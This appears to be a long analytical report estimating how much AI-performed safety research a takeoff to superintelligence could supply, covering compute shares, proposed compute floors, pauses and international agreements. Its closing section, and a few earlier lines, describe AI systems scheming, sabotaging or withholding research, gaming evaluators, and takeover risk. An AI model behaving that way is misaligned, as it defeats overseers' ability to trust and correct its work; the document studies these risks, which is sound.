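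### How speed changes the budget

It seems obvious that a shorter period leaves less room for safety work. Whether it does depends on why the period is short.

Suppose that getting from the start milestone to superintelligence takes a fixed amount of capability labor, R, measured in researcher-years. Let W be the average AI workforce, T the length of the period in years, and *c* and *s* the fractions of AI labor that go to capability research and to safety. The period ends when the capability researchers have done their work:

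R = *c* × W × T

Over the same period the safety researchers do

safety labor = *s* × W × T

Dividing one by the other removes both the workforce and the length:

safety labor = R × (*s* / *c*)

If 5 percent of the labor goes to safety and 50 percent to capabilities, safety gets one tenth of R, no matter how fast the period goes. In the illustration, a million researcher-equivalents, half of them working on capabilities for 1.5 years, do 750,000 researcher-years of capability work. One tenth of that is the 75,000 researcher-years of safety work given earlier.

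The next table starts from that case and shortens the period in three ways.

| Case | Average workforce | R, in researcher-years | Length | Safety labor, in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The illustration | 1 million | 750,000 | 18 months | 75,000 |
| Twice the workforce | 2 million | 750,000 | 9 months | 75,000 |
| Half the capability labor needed | 1 million | 375,000 | 9 months | 37,500 |
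| 90% of labor on capabilities | 1 million | 750,000 | 10 months | 42,000 |

Doubling the workforce halves the period but leaves total safety labor unchanged, because twice as many safety researchers work for half as long. Halving R halves both the period and total safety labor. Moving labor from other uses into capability research shortens the period and lowers the ratio *s* / *c*, which also reduces total safety labor.

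The amount of safety research therefore depends on how many researcher-years away superintelligence is. Davidson and Houlden report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in 2014, found transitions of days or weeks plausible. If a million researcher-equivalents, half of them on capabilities, reached superintelligence in two weeks, R would be only about 19,000 researcher-years, and safety would get about 1,900. With the same half on capabilities, doing 750,000 researcher-years of capability work in two weeks would take an average workforce of 39 million. Periods of weeks are therefore worrying mainly because they suggest that R is small, for instance because one unexpected discovery produced most of the progress.

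Two forecasters who both expect a one-year takeoff may still expect very different amounts of safety research if one thinks the AIs will be numerous and the other thinks the remaining problems are easy.

### Where the fixed-R argument fails

New chips also advance capabilities, and they arrive on a separate schedule from AI labor, but the argument assumes that AI labor is the only source of progress. Suppose superintelligence is three years of ordinary progress away. If half of ordinary progress comes from compute, 18 months of chip growth at the recent pace covers a quarter of the distance, and six months covers a twelfth. The AIs have less left to do in the slower case, so R is smaller, and so is the tenth of it that goes to safety.

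A shortage of chips can also increase the safety budget. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, the intelligence explosion stalls, and the developer reaches superintelligence only after it gets more computing power. During the delay, capability researchers achieve little, but safety researchers can keep working, so each month adds to the safety budget.

Even without new chips, R depends on how many experiments the developer can run. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, research progress depends on both labor and experiment compute, with diminishing returns to each. In the rough split Greenblatt gave 80,000 Hours, experiments use three times as much compute as AI workers. If the developer adds workers without running more experiments, each worker contributes less, and the parallelization penalty reduces that contribution further. A larger workforce therefore uses more researcher-years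 to make the same progress. Safety labor would rise along with R, but each researcher-year of it would probably achieve less for the same reasons.

Safety research can also shorten the period by advancing capabilities. In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project considers a developer that must use 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capabilities. Under the formula, safety research would get labor equal to five times R. But the project assumes that safety research on that scale would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent of compute on them directly. This doubles the effective capability share and cuts the labor for safety research to 2.5 times R.

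Another assumption is that the shares stay constant. Because most of the labor comes late, the shares at the end matter most. With the same 25-fold yearly growth, a developer might give safety 10 percent of its labor for the first year and 2 percent for the last six months, when competition is fiercest. Its safety share would average 7.3 percent over time, but only 3.5 percent of its total labor would go to safety. If it instead gave safety 2 percent for the first year and 10 percent for the last six months, the average over time would be lower, at 4.7 percent, but 8.5 percent of its total labor would go to safety.

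Human labor is the only part of the budget that always shrinks when the period is shorter. The 604 people in the 2025 count of technical safety staff would supply about 900 researcher-years in 18 months and 300 in six. That difference is trivial next to 75,000 researcher-years of AI work, but it would matter much more if developers gave safety only 0.1 percent of their AI labor, as in Cotra's example, because the AI work would then total 1,500 researcher-years. People also do some jobs that AI labor may not replace, such as deciding which results to rely on.

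### What still needs calendar time

If R is large and safety gets a fixed share of it, a six-month period can supply as much safety labor as an 18-month one. But it allows only a third as much time for anything that more workers cannot speed up.

Some research has to be done in sequence. Cotra points out that a deep theoretical problem may need several insights, each hard to reach without the one before. A hundred AIs working in parallel help only up to a point, because after one of them finds the first insight, there may still be three or four steps to go. Training imposes a similar limit. If testing a new alignment method takes a month-long training run, and researchers need the result before they can design the next test, they get 18 rounds in 18 months and four in four months, however many researchers there are.

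Capability researchers face the same limits, which is why Halstead gives some simulated takeoffs a minimum length. If both kinds of research were equally sequential, a shorter period would remove no more rounds of safety research than of capability research. The argument that speed hurts safety in particular therefore holds only if safety research is more sequential. That seems plausible for theoretical work, and Cotra expects AIs to be generally better at tasks with quick feedback, which would favor much capability research. The argument is weaker for safety research that resembles capability work.

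Human decisions are the clearer source of delay. Cotra says AIs could work out what kind of agreement would benefit both the United States and China and how to enforce it, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet, reach a decision and ratify the agreement. She thinks a society needs years to get used to the idea of such a treaty, so that work has to start before the period begins. Organizations are slow too. At Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, a grant could pass through two to four layers of approval, and she doubts that the same process could handle a sudden decision to spend a billion dollars on AI labor. Wiblin worries that companies with little time might still be debating whether to redirect their AIs to safety when it runs out.

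People also have to follow what the AIs are doing. Over 18 months, 75,000 researcher-years is the work of 50,000 researcher-equivalents, or 83 for each of today's 604 safety researchers. Over six months, it is the work of 150,000, or 248 for each. Cotra argues that for things to go extremely fast, AIs must also do most of the management, approval and review, because people can only go so fast. A developer that insisted on human review of both safety and capability research would lengthen the period for both. If it insisted on human review only for safety research, capability research would advance while people were still reviewing the safety results.

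## The share of compute given to safety

In the illustration, 5 percent of the AI workforce works on safety. Nobody outside the companies knows what share they would choose. They have made few promises about it, and Anthropic's published estimate of its current share covers only one week.

### Pledges and plans

The best-known promise is OpenAI's pledge in July 2023 to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, cites the pledge as a forerunner of today's proposals to regulate compute.

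The words "to date" excluded chips that OpenAI acquired later. Suppose the pledge meant a fifth of the mid-2023 stock, running continuously for four years. That would be about 3.7 percent of the compute OpenAI used over those years if its total compute doubled every year, or 0.4 percent if it doubled every six months.

OpenAI seems to have fallen short even of that. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team that was supposed to use the compute, left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to supplying the promised fifth.

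Also in 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called in *Science* for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This category is wider than alignment research, and the share applies only to the research budget, so it would come to less than a third of a company's chips.

Developers' current plans for the takeoff period contain neither figure and, as Cotra observed, set no share at all. She hopes developers will raise the share step by step as their AIs improve, because large corporations find it hard to do anything suddenly. She would also like them to report separately the shares of human labor, of the computing power that runs AIs inside the company, and of model fine-tuning that go to safety. A developer could give safety a large share of its human labor but almost none of the computing power that runs its AIs, which will matter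 far more.

Competition makes a voluntary promise hard to keep. Wiblin suggested to Cotra on 80,000 Hours that the companies could sign a contract to use, say, half their compute for safety, so that none fell behind the others. Cotra expected this to raise big antitrust problems, though Wiblin thought a government might help to coordinate it. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord. According to Gan, they committed to monitoring their models, with independent auditors and a board committee to oversee the controls, but the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research.

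### What the laboratories disclose

The fullest accounts come from Anthropic, which filed a registration statement with US regulators in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) breaks down its compute spending in the first half of the year. Of the $8.95 billion total, $2.38 billion (27 percent) went to serving paying customers and at most an estimated $640 million went to free access to Claude. That left at least $5.93 billion (66 percent) for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. A year earlier, serving paying customers had accounted for up to 44 percent of compute spending.

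None of these lines is specific to safety. Anthropic says in the filing that it manages compute as one pool and assesses it "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". In a separate estimate in September 2026, it put safety at about 6 percent of research compute, based on best-effort labels for one week of work.

If that week was typical, and if research compute means roughly the $5.93 billion, safety received about $360 million in the half-year, or 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute. The illustration's 5 percent is therefore slightly more than one safety-minded laboratory seems to give safety now, before the pressure of a takeoff. Gan also assumes 5 percent for safety in his model, with 50 percent for capability research and 45 percent for customers. That split gives safety 9 percent of research compute, about 1.5 times Anthropic's estimate.

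For other developers, outsiders can estimate only how compute is split between research and serving customers. According to figures Gan cites from the research institute Epoch AI, research and development accounted for about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. These figures don't measure safety's share, and the drop between them shows how quickly a split can change.

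### Why the share is hard to measure

Better bookkeeping would help, but much research counts as both safety and capability work. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and a better product. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two, and it thinks a regulator would have great difficulty telling them apart, partly because the company knows so much more about the work. Cotra imagines auditors asking each team leader what they are working on. She thinks this would take regulators with very deep technical knowledge, and that the United States doesn't really have them.

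A second problem is that not all safety compute goes to research. Some goes to experiments on how to build the next model safely, but some goes to testing products before release, or to monitoring, in which one AI checks what another is doing. The monitors that read more than a billion agent decisions at Anthropic in August 2026 may well have prevented harm, but that work is not research on how to align the agents' successors.

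Suppose a developer reports spending 6 percent of its compute on safety, and 4 of those 6 points are monitoring. The reported share would imply 90,000 researcher-years of safety research, but the true total would be 30,000. Monitoring also grows with the number of agents, so a developer's reported share could rise during a takeoff while its safety research shrank.

Published shares also have different denominators. Glass.ai's count of safety staff comes to about 3 percent of employees at four companies. Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute. Bengio and colleagues asked for a third of research budgets. At Anthropic in early 2026, that would have meant about 22 percent of all compute if the company had divided its chips in the same proportion as its money.

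The illustration treats 5 percent of the compute as 5 percent of the AI researchers, which is right only if safety teams split their chips between running AIs and running experiments the same way everyone else does. A safety team whose experiments needed large training runs could run fewer AI researchers on the same chips, and one that worked mostly on theory could run more.

### Compute floors

One of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals would set a minimum share by law. Once companies reach Automated Coder, the US government would require each frontier developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for published safety research. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, including training, experiments and the AIs that do the work.

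If the government set either floor high enough, that floor alone would slow capability research and so lengthen the takeoff period. The group recommends both because the first lets companies keep earning money and the second directs some of the freed chips to work on risk.

A developer could get around the customer floor by letting an outside firm use its chips to generate training data, counting the firm as a customer, and buying the data back. It could also train on records of its customers' conversations. The group would therefore have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on anything they keep from serving customers. Auditors with about as much access as a privileged employee would check the accounts, although the group thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

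For the safety floor, the group would have auditors check that the developer had published the research, rather than decide whether it counts as safety research. By default, the developer would have to release the results and code from everything it ran on the safety compute, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. It could also meet the floor by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. The group credits the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger with inspiring the idea.

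Publication works as a substitute for the test because it reduces what a developer gains by cheating. A company that did capability research on its safety compute would pay for all of the chips and then hand the findings to its competitors. It would be better off doing that research with its 5 percent. Anyone could also read the published work, so an egregious violation would be easy to spot.

Requiring developers to publish their safety research may make that research less relevant. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its newest training method makes models deceptive. The most useful experiment would use that method and the developer's production code, and the developer will not want to publish either. It may instead test an older method that its rivals already know, and learn less about the system it is building. A stricter publication rule is easier to enforce, but it gives developers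 more reason to do this.

The group tries to soften the trade-off by letting safety researchers appeal to the auditors to withhold more in particular cases. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability progress was disclosed. The group also wants to begin with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to do no harm even if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. The government would adjust the rules until they seemed to produce safety progress without too much capability progress, and only then raise the floor to 25 percent. Somebody would still have to judge what counts as safety and what counts as capabilities, but for the whole program rather than each experiment.

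Publication also gives a developer no reason to do the safety research well. A company that resented the rule could fill its quota with low-effort experiments that interested nobody. Donated compute would probably be used better, because a safety nonprofit wants the results.

The group thinks one alternative is competitive with its own proposal. Each developer would keep its safety research private, and auditors would verify that it was safety research and estimate how much the developer would gain by using any capability findings in its frontier models. The government would then adjust the floor to allow for those gains. This would keep the research relevant, but it requires the judgment calls that publication was meant to avoid.

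In the meantime, the group proposes that the government and the companies pilot a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent of compute. If the estimate of 4 percent is right, Anthropic would need to raise its share by only about a quarter to reach the bottom of that range, and having to publish its share would be a larger change.

### The illustration at four shares

The next table applies four shares to the illustration's million researcher-equivalents over 1.5 years. The last column assumes, as before, that people can rely on a fifth of the results.

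| Safety share | Where the figure comes from | Researcher-equivalents on safety | Researcher-years | Researcher-years, if a fifth is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Ten times the share in Cotra's example | 10,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| 5% | The illustration, and close to Anthropic's present share | 50,000 | 75,000 | 15,000 |
| 25% | The AI Futures Project's floor | 250,000 | 375,000 | 75,000 |
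| 33% | Bengio and colleagues' third, applied to all compute | 330,000 | 495,000 | 99,000 |

Even the first row has about 17 times as many researchers as today's technical safety field. The last row has 33 times as many as the first, a smaller spread than the hundredfold one from varying the number of tokens per researcher-second. But a developer or a government can choose the share, unlike the number of tokens a researcher's work takes.

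A publication rule could make safety research less relevant. Going by the table's labor figures alone, though, published research with 25 percent of compute would do worse than private research with 5 percent only if publication removed more than four fifths of the work's value. That seems like a large loss, but it is possible if the dangerous properties of new models come mostly from methods that developers keep secret.

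All four rows keep the period at 1.5 years, which assumes the extra safety compute is taken from serving customers. If it were taken from capability research, the period would be longer and the totals larger.

### Buying safety labor from outside

Funders outside the AI developers can also pay for AIs to do safety research, adding to the labor that developers supply from their own compute. When Cotra spoke to 80,000 Hours, more than 80 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries. She thought that within a few years most of the money might go to renting chips or buying access to AI models, if AIs had become better than most of the people the foundation funded. Wiblin described the strategy as keeping billions of dollars ready to spend very quickly once the intelligence explosion began.

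A foundation has the advantage of not racing anyone. It can also pay for work that developers have little reason to do, such as biodefense or better tools for public decisions.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 gives a rough price for safety research done by AI agents. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, nine Claude agents worked on a safety research problem for a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They recovered 97 percent of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23 percent in a week.

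That is $22.50 per agent-hour, or $45,000 for a 2,000-hour working year. If the two people worked 40 hours each, an agent-hour recovered about 0.4 times as much of the gap as a human hour, so a human-equivalent researcher-year would cost about $107,000. At these two costs, a billion dollars would buy between 9,000 and 22,000 researcher-years, roughly what a 1 percent share supplies in the table.

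This cost is probably too low for a takeoff. The agents had a score that showed whether they were succeeding, which much safety research lacks. On the other hand, the comparison understates the agents' work by treating the last part of the gap as no harder to close than the first. Greenblatt expected an AI research engineer to cost $10 million to $20 million a year at first, and at that price a billion dollars would buy only 50 to 100 researcher-years.

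Cotra sees two ways an outside buyer could fail to get a developer's best AIs. A developer far ahead of its competitors might keep them to itself and sell only something slightly better than its rivals' products. Or it might sell them, but at a price that reflects what it could earn by using the same chips to train a more powerful model.

She expects AI labor to be on sale at the start of the period to anyone who can afford it. Leading companies would be within about a month of each other, as in ordinary competitive markets, and investors would press for revenue. She is much less sure that this will still be true later. If each company's progress keeps accelerating, the leader pulls further ahead and can then afford to stop selling.

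Tom's Hardware quotes Anthropic as saying that customer demand has consistently exceeded the compute available, which suggests that even the early market could be tight. A foundation with a billion dollars would have to bid against customers Anthropic already cannot fully serve, and against Anthropic's own researchers.

Cotra suggests that a foundation hedge against a rise in the price of compute by owning assets that would gain value with it, such as shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. The foundation could also own chips, rent them out, and take them back for safety research during an intelligence explosion. It would still need an agreement with a developer to run the newest models on them.

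A foundation might also fail to act in time. Wiblin thought that if he were in charge of the money, he would dither for a long time, afraid of spending $10 billion on a false alarm and having nothing left. Cotra agreed that this was plausible. She worries most about AIs becoming excellent at mathematics or technical safety research while they are still poor at grantmaking, because the foundation's staff would then have little daily experience to convince them that it was time to spend. She suggests that foundations start now to track what share of their grants pays for AI labor and to repeatedly test which of their grantees' work AIs can do.

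Regulation could make it easier for outsiders to buy access to AI. The AI Futures Project's proposed customer floor would reserve most of a developer's chips for outsiders, though the developer wouldn't have to offer its best model. Another of the group's proposals would bar companies from using an AI for their own AI research until nine months after it finished training. The group expects that companies would then often release a model to the public before using it for that research, which would give a foundation access to better AI researchers than the developer's own capability teams had.

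## What a lead, a pause or an agreement adds

A developer that is racing its rivals can spare little labor for safety. It can get much more safety labor from the same chips if it stops advancing capabilities at a chosen point, moves its AI workforce to safety, and resumes when a rival is about to catch up. Finnveden's cautious group of developers does this, and on the recalculated figures each month of its lead provides about 57,500 researcher-years of safety work.

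### Turning months into labor

Take the illustration's 1,000,000 researcher-equivalents and Gan's split: 5 percent for safety, 50 percent for capability research and 45 percent for customers. If the developer stops for three months and moves the whole capability share to safety, the safety share rises to 55 percent and the pause supplies

1,000,000 × 0.55 × 0.25 = 137,500 researcher-years.

The entire 18-month takeoff supplies only 75,000 at a 5 percent share. A month of pause is worth 11 ordinary months.

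This assumes that the developer can redirect half a million AI researchers overnight, and Cotra doubts that large corporations can do anything suddenly. If the reassignment takes the first month, during which safety still gets 5 percent, the pause yields about 96,000 researcher-years. The extra labor also doesn't add time, so a three-month pause has room for only three training runs in sequence if each takes a month.

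The developer can pause only as long as its lead lasts, and a rival's current distance behind is a poor guide to how long that will be. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is about 4 to 8 months behind the United States in raw capability. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from algorithms that Americans discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind now, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not benefit from American companies' progress.

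American companies are much closer to one another. Cotra expects the leaders to be within about a month of each other at the start of the period, so a company that stopped alone would get about 46,000 researcher-years before a rival caught up. If the US government stopped all the American companies for a year, a single developer of the illustration's size could supply 550,000 researcher-years. Even a year may be optimistic, because a rival with its own automated researchers could close the gap faster than today's estimates suggest.

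Theft can end a lead at once, so a pause has to include security work. If a rival steals the paused model after one month of a planned three, the developer has done 46,000 researcher-years of safety work instead of 137,500, and the rival can start from the leader's best system. The AI Futures Project thinks US companies are far from being able to keep out a determined government. It also thinks a country that slowed down on capabilities while sprinting on security might end up with a larger lead at superhuman levels than one that raced and had its models stolen.

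### Where the pause falls

A pause that comes before AI can do safety research adds almost nothing to the budget. Today's 604 technical safety researchers would supply about 150 researcher-years in three months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he thinks the pause that some people wanted in 2023 made little sense. Models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so he thinks studying them would have taught researchers little about the models that matter. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

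Once AIs can do safety research, the size of the workforce when a pause begins determines how much research the pause adds. The next table varies only how fast the workforce grows, keeping its average over the 18 months at a million. It assumes that growth stops when the pause begins.

| When the three-month pause begins | Workforce doubles every six months | Workforce grows 25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
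| First day of the takeoff period | 41,000 researcher-years | 5,400 researcher-years |
| When the workforce reaches a million | 137,500 | 137,500 |
| Last day | 327,000 | 670,000 |

The AIs are also smarter later on, so the table probably understates the advantage of a late pause. The AI Futures Project argues that the risk from going too fast is also highest late in the period. This is one reason it would eventually prefer a ceiling on each company's monthly risk to a fixed limit on compute, because most of the time gained by a fixed limit comes while AIs are still fairly weak.

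However, a developer cannot just wait for the last day, because it doesn't know when that will be. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Alek Westover (2026) compares waiting for dangerous capability to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is can misjudge the brakes. Similarly, a developer's training run could produce a much more capable model than anyone expected.

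A developer that leaves a margin by pausing three months earlier gets 29 percent less labor if the workforce doubles every six months, and 55 percent less if it grows 25-fold a year. That is a large loss, but the developer can make it up by pausing for longer if its lead allows, so leaving a margin is less of a sacrifice than the table might suggest. Pausing earlier also means that a thief would get a weaker model.

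### What political will buys

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts strategies by how much political will they need and how much time it would provide. The last column of the table, which is not from Greenblatt, gives Plans A to C 55 percent of a million researcher-equivalents for the whole time, and Plan D between 0.1 and 1 percent over an ordinary 18-month takeoff.

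| Plan | Who acts | Time bought | Safety labor in the illustration, in researcher-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years | 5.5 million |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead for safety work | 1 to 3 years | 550,000 to 1.65 million |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months | 92,000 to 410,000 |
| D | A small team inside the company, with little compute | None to speak of | 1,500 to 15,000 |

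The figure for Plan A is especially crude because Greenblatt imagines a slow, controlled takeoff over those years, in which the workforce would not stay at a million. But the table shows how much depends on whether a company's leaders are willing to stop at all. Moving from Plan D to Plan C multiplies the labor at least sixfold, without government help.

In Plan C, the company would aim for a quick handoff, passing the safety work to AIs it has some reason to trust, even if the arrangement is "janky". In Plan D, the team would try to extract useful research from the AIs and prepare a plausibly safe handoff. Greenblatt also describes a Plan E, in which almost nobody is trying and the best use of effort is to build political will.

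Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his figure for Plan D as about 45 percent and concludes that political will could remove 84 percent of the risk, partly by giving safety work more time. The percentages are one person's judgments, and they don't isolate the effect of time, because a world that could agree to a ten-year slowdown would probably be more careful in other ways too. Greenblatt thinks people should put most of their effort into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

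Plan C's weakness is that the company has to want to do it while its rivals keep moving. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that every week a company holds back, rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security. But it has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

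When its lead runs out, the company must either resume or let somebody else go first. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks*, which plans for an imaginary developer called Magma, lists three outcomes that would end Magma's planning: Magma willingly lets itself be overtaken, it automates its own researchers, or there is a coordinated pause of more than about four months.

### Rules that slow every company

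A government can solve the problem of domestic rivals by slowing them all together. The simplest of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including models that companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers.

In that form, the pause would add time but no safety labor inside the developer. The 50 percent of the workforce that had been doing capability research and the 5 percent that had been doing safety research would both go to customers. Outside safety groups could buy some of that labor if they had the money. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve some compute for safety during a pause, but expects that to be complicated. It also describes two ways AI progress could continue during the pause. Companies could generate training data early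 for use later, and human engineers would go on making existing models cheaper to run, so the AI workforce would be larger when the pause ended.

Compared with compute floors, the group's proposed nine-month lag on the models that companies use for AI research would allow faster progress while AIs are weak and slower progress once they are strong. It would also delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself. If AI turned out not to speed up AI research much, the lag would have little effect, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming have less reason to oppose it.

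*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's modeled delays for shorter waits. These delays are medians of wide distributions and rest on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model.

| Wait before a new model can do AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to top-expert-dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
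| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The longer wait therefore adds roughly 1.5 to 3 months between the two milestones. At a 5 percent safety share, that is 6,000 to 12,500 extra researcher-years, compared with 137,500 from a three-month pause that moves the capability share to safety. The wait adds less because companies would still use older models for capability research. Safety teams might also be limited to older models, unless the rule exempted them, as the AI Futures Project would prefer.

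Delaying a single training run does even less. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Lifland's model predicts that a six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the run starts later but with better methods. The delay did free some human labor. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

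Cutting compute for capability research has a much larger effect. Thomas Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. In their example company, the capability share of compute falls from 64 to 19 percent, but the share for other research, including safety, rises only from 4 to 11 percent. Most of the freed compute goes to customers. Much of the extra year would come before AIs could do most of the research, when the workforce available for safety is still small. Larsen and Dean think the year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

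### One or two extra years

Amodei is more optimistic about a delay of that size. In his September 2026 essay he writes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if companies used it to advance alignment, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong." His plan has three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
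- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, the Anthropic co-founder would use the time to improve operations, such as monitoring and isolating AIs, and to work on alignment, interpretability and testing. He also wants to make the lead last longer. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and improving protection against theft and unauthorized distillation.

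Amodei does not want companies to halt capability research, so the conversion at the start of this section doesn't apply to his plan. One or two extra years would supply 50,000 to 100,000 researcher-years if safety kept its 5 percent share of a million researcher-equivalents, or 550,000 to 1.1 million if companies moved the capability share to safety. The real workforce would probably be smaller in either case, because he wants the extra time to come before AIs reach critical levels.

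His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He proposes the 60-to-90-day wait for all frontier companies, and says Anthropic will begin with 14 days as an experiment. Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) calls this almost not worth commenting on. Häggström optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude will separate the start of self-improvement from the dangerous level. Even if every day of waiting delayed progress by a full day, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. In Lifland's model, the actual delay to top-expert-dominating AI is about four weeks.

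Lifland mainly disagrees with Amodei about how hard the problem is. He doesn't think people are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AIs doing much of the research. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. The two positions are closer on what a single year would achieve, since the AI Futures Project also thinks that a year of breathing room, used wisely, would reduce the risk substantially.

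### Years at top-expert level

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published its preferred agreement as a scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. Its writers stress that it is a recommendation, not a forecast. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments jointly delay it to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the writers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

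The slowdown leaves a great deal of AI in use. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a pause at top-expert-dominating AI in the mid-2030s. The population of AIs at that level could double once or twice a year, but countries limit growth to one doubling a year by trading permits for compute. Even so, US employment falls to 8 percent of the population by 2036–37.

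If a developer in this world started with a million researcher-equivalents, doubled them every year for five years and assigned only 5 percent to safety, safety research would get about 2.2 million researcher-years, 30 times the illustration's budget. There would also be time for 60 consecutive rounds of month-long tests. The scenario therefore addresses two separate worries, that safety research will lack labor and that it will lack time.

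Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable, but not in three months and "probably not in time". Three months is the length of the pause worked out above, which supplied more labor than the whole takeoff. If he is right, the running example's 137,500 researcher-years would not solve alignment, either because that is too little labor or because the steps have to be done one after another. Someone who thinks alignment mostly requires running many experiments has much less reason to share his doubt.

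The amount of labor also depends on how long the agreement lasts. Because the workforce doubles every year, the last of the five years supplies about half the total, which would be lost if the agreement collapsed a year early. The AI Futures Project warns that the compute an agreement keeps out of capability research could produce a very fast takeoff once the agreement ends. After five doublings the developer would have 32 million researcher-equivalents. If half of them switched to capability research and superintelligence needed the 750,000 researcher-years assumed earlier, they would finish in about 17 days, though training runs and experiments would slow them down. To discourage a breakout, the group's scenario includes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction.

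One commenter on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement thought that, despite limits on chips, researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on computing power and the plan makes significant attempts to slow the rest.

The first reader wanted governments to restrict what researchers may share, with American and Chinese officials present in each other's laboratories. *AI 2040* instead proposes making all AI research public, partly because openness makes cheating easier to spot. Another commenter saw a problem with keeping the research secret, because if both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, either could run it without the other knowing. The agreement would then hold only if each government feared misaligned AI enough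 not to run the algorithm, even while suspecting that the other was running it.

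## How much of the labor can be trusted

The totals above count all the research that AIs produce, whether or not anybody can use it. The illustration adjusted for this with a guess that people could rely on a fifth of the results, but nothing so far supports that guess.

### How the work can fail

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks somebody will probably have AIs that match the best human experts at alignment research for a while before any loss of control, because an AI capable of taking over should also be capable of this research. He adds that even with enough time, compute and staff, the AIs could still fail to produce the research people need, because people can't judge the work or because the AIs are scheming.

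Developers train AIs partly by telling them which attempts at a task were good. If the evaluators have blind spots, training can teach even an AI with no hostile aim to exploit them. The AI may tell evaluators what they already believe, or find a way to pass a test without doing the task. It may also produce work that nobody knows how to judge.

A scheming AI could do bad work on purpose or hold back good work. Reviewers who are good at catching honest mistakes may miss faults that the AI has hidden. Carlsmith notes that physicists and biologists developed their review methods without facing much deliberate sabotage.

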